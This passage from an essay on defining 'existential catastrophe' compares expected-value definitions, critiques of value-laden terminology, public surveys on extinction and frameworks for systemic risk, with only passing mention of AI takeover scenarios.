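| Collapse with a 30% chance of full recovery | 30 | 70 | Yes | No |
| World government that makes the future 5% worse | 95 | 5 | No | No |

Greaves suggests 90 percent for α and adds that 50 percent would also be reasonable. She considers this vagueness desirable because the concept itself is vague at this point. The definition still improves on Bostrom's "drastically" by confining the vagueness to a single number, so two people who disagree about the collapse in the table can see that they disagree only about that number.

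Ord left his threshold vague on purpose too. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes his explanation that most of humanity's potential has to be lost, with very little of it left over. The collapse in the table destroys most of the potential but leaves more than very little. Convergence Analysis would settle the matter by requiring the loss of "the vast majority" of the potential, which points towards the higher threshold. MacAskill and Assadi's grand challenges have a lower threshold, equivalent to an α of 0.1 percent, and include large improvements as well as losses.

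Setting the threshold as a fraction of whatever humanity has left has awkward consequences, because a second existential catastrophe can follow the first. If the dictators in the table find the one remaining way out and block it, the outlook falls from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that this is another existential catastrophe, although it lowers the outlook by only one point on the original scale, compared with 99 for the takeover.

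Whether a loss crosses the threshold also depends on where one event ends and the next begins. Three setbacks that each destroy 30 percent of the remaining value reduce the outlook from 100 to about 34. At α = 50 percent, none of the three is an existential catastrophe, but they would be one if counted as a single long decline. Convergence Analysis wants the term to cover disasters with no obvious turning point, such as AI researcher Paul Christiano's scenario in which a world run by AI goes wrong and people never agree on when it did. Someone would have to decide what counts as the event before applying the formula to such a scenario.

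### Bad news and bad events

The symbol E(C) leaves open how to recalculate the odds once C happens. Greaves illustrates this with a case called Secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for most people. They organize a resistance and reasonably hope to win. In fact, advanced AI has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Then the public finds out. It seems natural to say that the catastrophe was the takeover, not the public's discovery that it was permanent.

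One way to recalculate is conditioning, the ordinary method of updating on evidence. You discard every possibility in which C does not happen and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Suppose that before the discovery people gave the regime a 10 percent chance of being permanent, with a future worth 0, and a 90 percent chance of falling, with a future worth 100, so their outlook was 90. In nearly all the possibilities where they find convincing proof of permanence, the regime really is permanent, so conditioning on the discovery lowers the outlook to close to 0. That loss is large enough for the discovery to count as an existential catastrophe.

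The other way is counterfactual imaging. You take each possibility in which C does not happen and ask what would have followed if C had happened, holding fixed everything that C does not cause. Finding a document does not make a regime permanent, so if the regime was going to fall, it still will, and the document must be misleading. The 10 percent and the 90 percent therefore do not change, the outlook is still 90, and the discovery is not a catastrophe.

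The same split appears in Newcomb's problem, in which someone may take one box or two, and taking only one is good evidence that a predictor has already put a fortune in it. Conditioning favours taking one box, while imaging favours taking both because the choice cannot change what is already inside. Greaves prefers imaging for her definition, though she grants that counting the discovery as a catastrophe would do little harm in practice. People probably could not make the bad news less likely without also giving up the chance of good news.

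Imaging handles the discovery well, but the takeover needs more care. Greaves uses evidential probabilities, which are the probabilities that a given person's evidence supports. Suppose that before the takeover the outlook was 100 and the evidence gave any new dictatorship a 10 percent chance of lasting forever. Imaging on "a dictatorship takes over" then lowers the outlook only to 90, which is not a catastrophe at either threshold. Imaging on "a dictatorship takes over and can never fall" lowers it to 0. Both descriptions refer to the same event, and a member of the inner circle, who has better evidence, would get 0 from the first description too. Greaves accepts that whether something is an existential catastrophe is relative to an evaluator and a time, which seems a fairly serious drawback for a term meant to help people coordinate.

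Because the definition depends on the odds at a particular time, it faces a further puzzle. Suppose a permanent tyranny began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since. In 2023 the odds already reflect it, so assuming that it happened doesn't change them, and the tyranny appears not to be an existential catastrophe. Greaves answers that we should ask whether it *was* an existential catastrophe, using the odds from before it happened. She adds that philosophers of science face a similar problem in explaining how facts that everyone already knows can support a new theory, and that whatever solves their problem should solve hers.

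Using objective chances, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord had in mind, would avoid both puzzles. The chance that a regime is permanent can be close to 1 even if nobody suspects it, so the takeover in Secret lock-in would count and the discovery would not. These have to be everyday chances, such as the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis, which President Kennedy put at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The chances of fundamental physics would not work, because if physics is deterministic, the future that actually happens has always had a chance of 1. Greaves thinks everyday chances could work, but one would have to specify whether the relevant chances are those of biology, psychology or political science, and she finds evidential probabilities less trouble.

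### What "potential" could mean

Most writers in the field still talk about humanity's potential, and Greaves considers three things they could mean. The most literal is the value of the best future that remains possible, which can shrink but never grow. She compares losing potential in this sense to staying home from a party where you would have met the love of your life, after which the best life you could have had may no longer be possible.

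The dictatorship in the table is a version of her counterexample, which she calls Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch. As long as there is a 1 percent chance of overthrowing the regime, the best possible future is as good as it was before. Humanity's potential would be intact, so the takeover would not be an existential catastrophe. Strictly speaking, perhaps nothing would be, because Greaves points out that a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity even after extinction. A defender might reply that only realistic possibilities should count, but "realistic" here can only mean "likely enough", so the definition would then depend on probabilities.

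Potential could also be defined as the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can from now on. Greaves thinks this leaves out the cases that the broad concept was supposed to include. A permanent tyranny is terrible because people, including the tyrants, will not do the best thing available. If we assume that they will, the dictator gives up power and no potential is lost.

The remaining candidate is expected value itself. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, adds nothing to expected value, and that the official definition would be clearer without the word. Ord deliberately did not say how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential, but he did write that a catastrophe may leave "some remote chance of recovery". That phrase makes no sense on the literal reading but fits the expected-value reading well.

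### Permanence and the cost of detail

Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves in correspondence that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages, since scientists are often reluctant to use value-laden terms in their work and people with different values might find a neutral term easier to use. Greaves is not convinced. Scientists can make a value judgment that a particular scenario, such as a permanent AI-enforced regime, is worth studying, and then study it in neutral language. A neutral definition also wouldn't remove the disagreement about values, because people who agree on which events are existential catastrophes may still disagree about whether those events are bad. The only purely descriptive definition proposed so far is premature extinction, which she has already rejected as too narrow.

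Greaves does see a use for adding some descriptive conditions to a value-based definition, such as permanence. In a case called Short-lived astronomical suffering, a sadist creates more people this century than the expected number from the year 2200 onwards, and tortures them all. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life goes on as before. The loss of expected value could be as large as in extinction, so the case counts as an existential catastrophe under the inequality. But nobody expects anything like it to happen, and all the cases people worry about involve lasting damage. Greaves therefore puts permanence back into her preferred definition, "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity".

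A reading that she sketches in a footnote suggests how to restore the word without reviving the old difficulty about regimes that can end. On this reading, damage is permanent if, whatever later date we choose, it lowers the expected value of the future from that date on. The sadist's crime makes no difference to the value of the future after 2200, so its damage is not permanent. Judged on the day of the takeover, the dictatorship that humanity has a chance of escaping lowers the expected value of the future from every later date by about 99 percent, so its damage is permanent even if humanity does escape.

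The same reading faces an objection from Torres (2015), who argued in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that "permanent" rules out a disaster that cripples civilization for millions or even billions of years before it recovers. After the recovery, the future is as good as it would have been without the disaster. So a condition strict enough to exclude the sadist also excludes a billion-year dark age, which could easily destroy most of humanity's expected value. The definition could instead require damage that lasts for most of humanity's remaining time, but "most" would then need its own threshold.

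Greaves describes the general choice as one between informativeness and "simplicity and breadth of applicability". Each added condition makes a definition more informative about the events it covers but reduces their number, much as in Sartori's ladder. She mentions that one could also require the catastrophe to come from badly managed new technology. That would include engineered pandemics and dangerous AI but exclude an asteroid impact.

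### Values and assumptions inside the words

Torres's main complaint was about the word "potential". A transhumanist may think that humanity fulfils its potential by becoming posthuman, with ever more technology and economic growth. An anarcho-primitivist may think it does so by going back to hunting and gathering. Others would measure progress by happiness instead of output. Torres argued that no "facts of the matter" could settle who is right.

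Replacing "potential" with expected value doesn't answer this complaint, because the formula is exact only after somebody supplies the values. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that "value" stands for whatever we care about and want in the world. If everyone became foragers forever, the transhumanist might put the outlook at 5 and the primitivist at 150. Both could apply the inequality correctly, and the transhumanist would report an existential catastrophe while the primitivist reported a triumph.

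Torres also described two extinction scenarios. In the first, humans slowly evolve into a wiser and kinder species, so *Homo sapiens* disappears without anything going wrong. Greaves's wording handles this case. In the second, the first person to have their mind copied onto a computer is a religious extremist. The copies multiply, make themselves superintelligent, and violently destroy humanity, then settle the cosmos and live happily from then on. Intelligent life from Earth survives and flourishes, so by Bostrom's definition this is not an existential catastrophe.

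Greaves would have to say something similar if the copies really have wonderful lives, because on her impartial view it does not matter in itself who has the good future. Torres proposed, only as a starting point, to define the victims of an existential catastrophe as the present population or "any future population that we care about". This definition gives the expected answer in both stories, but it depends on the sympathies of whoever is speaking, and the extremist's copies would presumably care about themselves.

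Arepo (2022) later criticized the vocabulary as a whole in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, a post on an effective altruism forum. Arepo objected that a civilization could live happily on Earth until the sun dies and still count as an existential catastrophe because it never spread to the stars. By the same terminology, it would also be an existential catastrophe if everyone came to believe that there is no need to create vast numbers of extra happy people. Arepo strongly favours creating them, but still thought that the terminology should not decide the question in advance.

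A simple calculation supports Arepo. Suppose that a future in which humanity settles space is worth 195, that one in which it stays at home is worth 5, and that the two are equally likely. The expected value of the future is then 100, and staying at home would lower it by 95. Greaves discusses this kind of case and suggests that one may refuse to call "humanity never settles space" an event, since it consists of something not happening. That seems reasonable if humanity simply never goes, but not if it decides to stay. A worldwide treaty against settling space would be an event, and it would reduce the expected value just as much.

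Arepo found another assumption in the word "catastrophe". People who concentrate on catastrophes assume that the events which do the most damage now also matter most for the far future. This is plausible for extinction, but nobody has shown that it holds for lesser disasters. A definition based on expected value does somewhat better, because it allows that a quiet constitutional change could reduce the expected value of the future more than a war. The word "existential" is still misleading for outcomes in which everybody goes on existing, and Greaves has some sympathy with people who object to it for that reason. She keeps it for continuity with earlier work.

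Readers of the post also argued about "humanity". One thought the word encourages people to forget other animals and preferred "sentient beings". Another quoted Ord's explanation that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons, and that he does not think only humans count. The first reader answered that many people will never see the explanation. Greaves's "Earth-originating intelligent sentient life" would avoid some of this confusion, but she too abbreviates it to "humanity".

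### Can anyone fill in the numbers?

Arepo's most practical objection was that nobody can tell which side of a threshold a real disaster would fall on. The chance that humanity will die out early is hard to estimate even today, and on some assumptions it is already so high that our prospects are poor. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* examines the related objection that the far-future effects of our actions may be nearly impossible to predict.

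*Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025) collects evidence on how quickly forecasts lose accuracy. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic experts, accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Even superforecasters, who were chosen for their accuracy, made roughly twice as much error a year before an event as just before it. Yet well-known estimates of the value of reducing existential risk assume that people will go on having good lives for between 100 million and 10 billion years.

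How much this matters depends on the event. The inequality compares losses, so applying it doesn't require knowing the total value of the future. Extinction destroys all of the expected value of humanity's survival, whatever that value is, so it passes any threshold. Tetlock's findings about elections and economies are little reason to doubt that extinction would be permanent. A hopeless tyranny whose subjects have lives barely worth living also passes almost any threshold.

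But even extinction counts as an existential catastrophe only if humanity's survival has positive value, and Kruus doubts that anyone knows whether the distant future will contain more good than bad. If it won't, the inequality misclassifies events. If extinction has a value of 0 and the present outlook a value of −10, then with α at 50 percent, an event must cause a "loss" greater than −5 to count. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, so every trivial event becomes an existential catastrophe, while extinction, with a loss of −10, does not. Greaves openly assumes that premature extinction would be very bad, and the example shows how much the inequality depends on that assumption.

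The expected value might not exist. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, illustrates this with the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives a prize or a penalty that depends on the number of tosses. The stakes grow so quickly that the expected value would be the infinite sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. Adding the terms in a different order can give any total, so the game has no particular expected value. Wilkinson argues that our evidence about the distant future plausibly gives us probabilities that create a similar problem. E would then be undefined, and the inequality would be neither true nor false of anything.

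He also argues that a stronger theory of choice can still compare such prospects, and Greaves invites anyone who prefers another theory to use it in place of expected value. But the inequality requires more than a ranking, because we can't say that an event destroys half of something without knowing how large the differences between prospects are.

The formula is most useful for cases like the collapse in the table, which are also the hardest to estimate. At α = 50 percent, someone who gives the survivors a 30 percent chance of full recovery should call the collapse an existential catastrophe, and someone who gives them a 60 percent chance should not. Research on how societies rebuild could bring their estimates closer together if they mean the same thing by "recovery". Arepo found writers using the word to mean the return of industry, the return of today's technology, or a space programme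 capable of reaching other worlds.

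## Would confining the term to extinction free it from disputed values?

If the formula for existential catastrophe is exact only after somebody supplies the values, one could switch to "extinction", a term that needs none. Whether any humans are alive is a matter of fact, and a transhumanist and an anarcho-primitivist would count them the same way. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021) makes the fullest case for separating facts from values here. When they released it as a preprint, both worked in the field, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

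### A billion comfortable years

In the published version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the usual definitions of existential risk depend on total utilitarianism, transhumanism and strong longtermism. They call this combination the "techno-utopian approach". Strong longtermism is the view that, in at least some situations, we ought to choose whatever we expect to be best for the long run.

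Estimates of how many people could live in the future show how these beliefs affect the definition. One low estimate, which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth, is 10^16. Bostrom's highest estimates, for a civilization that spreads through space and runs simulated minds, reach 10^58. Someone who accepts the higher figure and values the future by adding up lives must conclude that humanity would lose almost all of that value by staying on Earth, however well people lived.

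Cremer and Kemp's main example is a sustainable, equitable society that lasts for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's 2013 scheme classifies this as permanent stagnation and therefore as an existential catastrophe, like a nuclear war next year that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find it unintuitive to treat the two as morally equivalent.

Two things can belong to the same category without being equally bad, as murder and shoplifting do. But Bostrom's maxipok rule ignores differences within the category, so it gives no reason to prefer the quiet billion years to the war. The objection is therefore strong against Bostrom but weaker against Greaves, whose inequality lets users supply their own values. Someone who thinks the quiet billion years would achieve most of what matters can enter that judgment, and the society then does not count as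 an existential catastrophe.

Cremer and Kemp also argue that few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey, only 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90 percent were men, with a median age in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp grant that an unpopular view may be correct, but they worry about power, because researchers in the field advise governments on dangers that everyone faces and get much of their funding from a few very rich donors.

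### Does leaving "potential" undefined help?

Ord's definition looks more neutral, since he doesn't say which future would fulfil humanity's potential. He proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a low level and then hold a "Long Reflection" in which people work out together what they want from the future. Cremer and Kemp object to this order, arguing that nobody can protect humanity's potential, or know that it is safe, before deciding what it consists of. Even calling a future dystopian requires a judgment that Ord's plan postpones.

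They concede that almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike could remove options that people with very different values care about. Ord can start with those risks. The difficulty comes with measures that protect some options by giving up others. A transhumanist may see slower technological progress as a threat to humanity's potential, while someone else may see faster progress as the threat. Reflection in the distant future cannot help a government decide between them now.

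Cremer and Kemp also doubt that Ord's definition stays neutral when he applies it. The last chapter of *The Precipice* dwells on settling space and on transhumanist hopes. Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, but they find no explanation of why farming, cities or states would bring humanity closer to its potential. Someone who cares most about equality or freedom might not miss these. In one respect they prefer Bostrom's commitment to technological maturity, because he states it openly and readers can reject it.

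This last argument is about honesty more than breadth, and it seems right. It applies just as much to a narrow definition whose users do not state their reasons.

### Four subjects in place of one

The remedy that Cremer and Kemp propose is to divide the field's work into four areas. The questions in the right-hand column are illustrations.

| Area | What it covers | A question that belongs there |
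|---|---|---|
| Extinction ethics | How good or bad human extinction would be on different moral views | Would a painless extinction wrong anybody? |
| Existential ethics | How good or bad different forms of society are, today and in the far future | Is a society that stops inventing things a failure? |
| Catastrophic risk | What makes global catastrophes more likely | How much smoke would a nuclear war put into the upper atmosphere? |
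| Extinction risk | What makes human extinction more likely, including global catastrophes | Could the survivors of a nuclear winter feed themselves? |

They consider the last two areas suited to scientific risk analysis and the first two more philosophical. A climate modeller could then work on nuclear winter without first taking a view on posthuman happiness. The division would also prevent the common mistake of journalists reporting Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as a one in six chance of extinction, which is a much stronger claim.

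The proposal covers global catastrophes that people survive as well as extinction, and it leaves to existential ethics the question of which societies would be ruinous. Cremer and Kemp say that some scholars may prefer to study only extinction risk. They also admit that risk analysis "will always be at least partly subjective and value-laden", and hope only to make it less so by stating assumptions and defining terms.

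The separation is hardest to maintain when someone has to decide what to do. Cremer and Kemp are alarmed by Bostrom's suggestion that preventing some catastrophes might require extreme policing and surveillance of everyone, since an authoritarian state could take over such a system. But a researcher who reports only extinction risk would record the benefit of the surveillance and not this danger. Cremer and Kemp accept that checking whether a safety measure is proportionate will require some existential ethics. So their division works for research papers, but a government would have to recombine the four parts.

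### The word "existential"

The humanities scholars Schuster and Woods (2021) make a different complaint about the field's values. In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, they say they have found no essay or interview by anyone in the field that discusses what "existential" means. They think its researchers use the word simply for a threat to human existence as a whole, and ignore the existential philosophers, who had been writing about existence and mortality since the nineteenth century.

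Schuster and Woods describe existential philosophy as starting from the experience of an embodied person who will die and has to make sense of life without any guarantee. They take from Heidegger the idea that caring about the world and about others is part of being a person, rather than something people first exist alone and then decide to do. They take from Simone de Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon the point that society puts some people at much greater risk than others because of their sex or race. They conclude that reducing existential risk makes sense only when it confronts concrete suffering, such as that caused by colonialism, racism and economic oppression.

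Their claim about the literature is no longer true, and may never have been. Greaves discusses the word, though only in a footnote and without discussing existentialism. She suggests that the broad concept does concern the existence of something, namely a flourishing future for humanity.

Confining the term to extinction would not satisfy Schuster and Woods. They reject the idea that birth and death are purely biological facts, so counting survivors would miss what they think matters about dying. Their own proposal would bring more disputed values into the concept, since it includes positions on oppression, capitalism and what people owe one another. They may be right about all of these, but their proposal would not give risk analysts a neutral concept.

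### What do other people think is bad about extinction?

Cremer and Kemp say researchers should know what the public thinks before dismissing it. The most direct evidence comes from *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, in which Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of Parfit's comparison to a total of about 2,500 Oxford students and members of the public in Britain and the United States.

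Participants in the control group read about three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Schubert and colleagues used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 percent to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst were then asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying, or the one between 80 percent and everyone dying. Those who chose the second difference were counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

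Other groups read altered versions:

- In the animals version, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people.
- In the sterilization version, nobody died, but 80 or 100 percent of people became unable to have children.
- The salience version added a reminder to consider long-term consequences, and pointed out that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe.
- In the utopia version, survivors went on to a very long future without war, crime or depression.

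Schubert and colleagues also gave the control and utopia versions to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad, out of those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
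| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Animals | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Salience | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The control results support Cremer and Kemp. Without prompting, most of the public did not make the judgment Parfit's argument depends on, while the people who work on the problem overwhelmingly did. Schubert and colleagues suggest that the public was thinking about the victims, which would explain why the share making this judgment rose when the victims were zebras. Sterilization had a similar effect in Britain, but the smaller rise in the United States was not statistically significant.

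The rest of the table is less favourable to them. One short reminder doubled the British figure, and the promise of a good future produced a large majority in every group. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that the answers depend heavily on the framing. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a Future of Life Institute article about the findings, the researchers conclude that laypeople's views on how bad extinction would be "may be relatively unstable". Since three quarters of people adopt the view after reading a paragraph, it is hardly a fringe position, but it is not a settled conviction either.

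Some features of the design make the percentages hard to interpret. Participants in the control version were not told whether the survivors would recover. Someone who expected the survivors to die out or live in misery could reasonably find the first difference greater while agreeing with Parfit about what matters. The utopia version made several changes at once, because its description of extinction also mentioned the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture. A third of the Oxford students in the control group did not give the expected ranking, so they never got the second question.

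The study gives more support to caring about the future than to the rest of the techno-utopian approach. The study's utopia had happier people and no wars, but no posthumans or simulated minds. In a separate US survey of 183 people, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, as total utilitarians believe. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint. They didn't ask about permanent tyranny or a billion years without progress, so their results don't test Cremer and Kemp's guess about that society.

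Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked why extinction would be bad. The reasons their US participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure to meet a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. The first two are about more than the deaths, but neither requires adding up the happiness of future people.

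They also tested whether people would give extinction more priority after learning to reason with expected value, which Greaves uses in her definition. Participants spent 10 to 15 minutes on the method and most passed the practice questions, but their priorities did not change. In another of the surveys, Americans ranked extinction sixth out of eight social problems, below homelessness and law and order but above transport and car crashes. Yet when Coleman and colleagues had asked a different sample about extinction on its own, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Anyone basing the definition on public opinion would have to choose between these answers.

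### A review that counts only extinction

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) is a review article that confines its subject to extinction. It keeps as far as possible to the question "what could kill everyone, and how likely is it to happen?" and leaves the ethical debates to a short section near the end.

The narrow question is useful because it separates dangers that writers often list together. One group of researchers used the survival record of the genus *Homo* to put the chance of extinction from natural causes at less than 1 in 870,000 a year. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible route from a natural pandemic to extinction. He also thinks a nuclear war between the United States and Russia is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Such a war could kill more than 5 billion people by one estimate, though other modellers expect much less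 soot and so a milder disaster. Loss of control over an AI with superhuman abilities is the scenario with the most direct link to extinction, but the evidence for it is largely expert judgment.

Each of these findings can be true or false regardless of one's view of utilitarianism. To arrive at them, researchers have to explain how a disaster would reach the last scattered groups of survivors, a step that a vaguer term such as "civilizational threat" would let them skip.

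But the evidence is not always about extinction alone. ÓhÉigeartaigh says he will use "existential risk" and extinction risk interchangeably where extinction is at issue. He then calls Ord's estimate of one in six similar to the 19 percent chance of extinction by 2100 from a 2008 survey of experts, although Ord's figure also includes collapse and dystopia. He describes Ord's one in ten for AI as a probability of extinction, but it too covers existential catastrophe of any kind. A large survey of AI researchers that he cites asked about extinction "or an equivalently bad outcome". If a careful author who has chosen the narrow question still has to answer it with broad numbers, changing the term will not be enough, and someone would also have to survey the experts again about extinction alone.

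His conclusion also shows that little follows from the narrow answer alone. He doubts that nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could plausibly end the species, yet he thinks their likelihood and consequences strongly justify trying to prevent them. He adds that a civilization that avoids them would be better placed to deal with a real threat of extinction. The first reason does not depend on extinction, and the second treats extinction as one danger among others that a well-run society would be ready for.

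### Separate outcomes under a broad heading

Another way to narrow the discussion is to keep the broad term but require every claim to say which outcome it is about. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, released in October, complain that public debate runs together mass death, failed states, the end of technological civilization, human extinction and a lasting loss of control by humans. They count three of these possible outcomes as existential:

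- *Extinction* means that no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. A catastrophe that kills billions falls short of this, and so does one that leaves everybody sterile, until the last person dies.
- *Irreversible collapse* means that people survive but have permanently lost the capacity for a viable civilization. This need not resemble the present one.
- *Permanent disempowerment* means that people have lost any meaningful influence over where civilization is going, with no realistic way to get it back. They could be numerous and prosperous.

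Evidence for one outcome does not establish another. Showing that an AI system could destroy the world's power grids does not show that civilization could never recover, and evidence that it could never recover does not show that everybody would die.

Sienicki and Sienicki express the same point in probabilities. Let F be some hazardous process involving AI, and let E_bio, E_civ and E_agency be the three outcomes in the order above. An existential catastrophe is then the event that at least one of them happens:

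E = E_bio ∪ E_civ ∪ E_agency.

The chance of avoiding E, given F, is the chance that none of the three outcomes happens, which generally can't be found by multiplying the chances of avoiding each. Suppose that F gives each outcome a 10 percent probability. The chance of avoiding all three is 90 percent if they always occur together and 70 percent if no two ever do. Multiplying gives about 73 percent, which is correct only if the three are independent, and they are not, since extinct people have no influence over anything. Readers given a single figure for "existential risk" therefore cannot tell what the separate probabilities were or what assumption was used to combine them.

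The method also shows where value judgments enter. Extinction can be established by counting people, but identifying collapse requires deciding which capacities a viable civilization needs. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that identifying disempowerment requires "normative judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests are represented". People who disagree about disempowerment can still share their work on extinction, which is most of what Cremer and Kemp wanted from their division.

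### The values that extinction brings with it

Even a definition limited to extinction requires a decision about whom to count, and biology doesn't settle it. Cremer and Kemp want to study *Homo sapiens*, partly because researchers can ask living people what they hope for. Greaves would also count successors who are as intelligent and sentient as we are. If humanity gradually gave way to genetically altered descendants, it would be extinct under a strict species definition but not under hers.

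The word "premature" raises a similar problem, because anyone who uses it has to say how long humanity ought to last. Arepo's argument for an extinction-only term depends on such a judgment. In Bostrom's examples of permanent collapse and stagnation, people never leave Earth and so die out much sooner than they could have. Arepo argues that most of the loss comes from this early end, so these states can count as premature extinction and need no separate category. The argument does not work for every permanent state.

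Confining the term to extinction would make it simpler but no more neutral. Extinction in a billion years is early only by comparison with a future in space, and only someone who values that future highly will think that most of the loss lies there. Cremer and Kemp's sustainable society, which counted as an existential catastrophe under the broader term, would still count as a case of extinction. To avoid this, an extinction-only term needs a fixed period, such as the next hundred years, which Coleman and colleagues used in several of their questions. The choice of a century is arbitrary, but it is open for everyone to see.

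People also disagree about whether extinction is bad, and why. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 66 to 70 percent of participants in the United States and China said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, 21 to 27 percent called it neither good nor bad, and 7 to 9 percent called it good. Philosophers disagree too. Cremer and Kemp cite Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born. Others have argued that extinction would wrong past generations by wasting their sacrifices. In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, Finneron-Burns (2021) replies that one such argument is ambiguous about what it means to realize the benefits of a sacrifice, and assumes without support that "existential benefits" exist and matter.

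None of this makes the word "extinction" value-laden, although a term for a purely factual event easily becomes a term of alarm as well. People who welcome extinction and people who dread it can agree on whether it has happened. Their disagreement affects the reason for having a research field. Nobody would fund institutes to estimate the date of human extinction if it didn't matter to them, and choosing to study extinction over other outcomes already involves a judgement about what is worth preventing. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) make a related point in *Existential risk assessment*, that "existential catastrophe" can have both normative and non-normative definitions.

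The most serious drawback of confining the term to extinction is that it would omit outcomes such as permanent tyranny. For someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering, the term would then refer to the wrong event.

Cremer and Kemp briefly suggest a compromise when they say it may be easier to begin by specifying dystopias that are unacceptable under most theories of value than to agree on humanity's potential. A short list of named outcomes could include extinction and a permanent regime that keeps nearly everyone in misery, and leave out the comfortable plateau. This would answer their best objection to Bostrom while still covering the case that the extinction-only term handles worst. People would still disagree about some regimes, but most would agree that the worst ones belong on the list.

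Permanent collapse is harder to classify, because Cremer and Kemp deny that a long future without industry must be a bad one. For many practical purposes nobody has to settle this. A nuclear war or pandemic that ended industrial civilization would probably kill billions, so people have an overwhelming reason to prevent it whatever they think of the foraging life that would follow. But a tyranny could become permanent without killing anyone, so counting deaths or survivors would not detect it.

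## Should the term include slow ecological and systemic damage?

Researchers disagree about which causes to study as well as which outcomes to count. Bostrom's definition does not mention causes, so a civilization that declines over two centuries and never recovers has suffered an existential catastrophe, just as one destroyed in an afternoon has. But the field's early researchers focused mostly on single catastrophic events, such as an asteroid impact or an attack by a hostile superintelligence. Their critics want the field to study overfishing, fragile supply chains and bad institutions as well, and some want to call these risks "existential" too.

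### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

An influential case for the wider search comes from Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter they first presented at a Cambridge conference in 2016. They largely accept Bostrom's account of the outcomes to avoid. Their complaint is that researchers have considered too few ways of getting there. They borrow a formula from disaster studies:

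Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

A hazard is an outside source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness in society that makes people more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is the contact between the two. In their words, "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". In an earthquake, the shaking is the hazard, weak buildings are the vulnerability, and building them in an earthquake zone creates the exposure.

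Nobody has units for these three quantities, so the multiplication is not literal. But it shows that people can reduce a risk by working on any of the three. For example, stronger buildings save lives even though nobody can stop an earthquake. One exception would be a physics experiment that went wrong and made this part of space uninhabitable. Liu and colleagues accept that people can only deal with such a hazard directly.

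They then sort vulnerabilities and exposures by how people come to have them.

| How it arises | Example of a vulnerability | Example of an exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological: it comes with being human and living on Earth | People need a steady supply of food, water and air | Supervolcanoes can erupt on the only planet people live on |
| Passive vulnerability, indirect exposure | Nobody has deployed an asteroid defence, although the technology exists | Fishing fleets take more fish than the sea can replace |
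| Active vulnerability, direct exposure | Farmers everywhere grow the same few staple crops, which one engineered disease could attack | People clear forests that they depend on |
| Intentional | Nuclear powers keep missiles ready to launch on a warning that could be false | Governments keep arsenals big enough to risk a nuclear winter, because they want to deter attack |

The last three kinds of vulnerability match the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention. This helps in deciding what a law could do, since legislation cannot remove people's need for food, but a government can take its missiles off alert. But Liu and colleagues admit that the line between passive and active vulnerability is thin, and they describe direct and indirect exposure in almost the same words.

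The "boring apocalypses" of the title are collapses without a spectacular cause. Liu and colleagues argue that an existential catastrophe doesn't require a hazard that could end civilization by itself. If a society has become fragile enough, an ordinary shock may bring it down. Fragility alone doesn't cause the collapse, but the shock could be a series of small events that nobody notices.

Liu and colleagues draw their evidence from studies of past civilizations, some of which declined slowly while others fell quickly after a small disturbance. Those collapses were limited, and people elsewhere carried on, but Liu and colleagues argue that once-separate civilizations have now merged, so a failure could reach everyone. That is a good reason to study the possibility of global collapse, but the historical cases can't show how likely it is.

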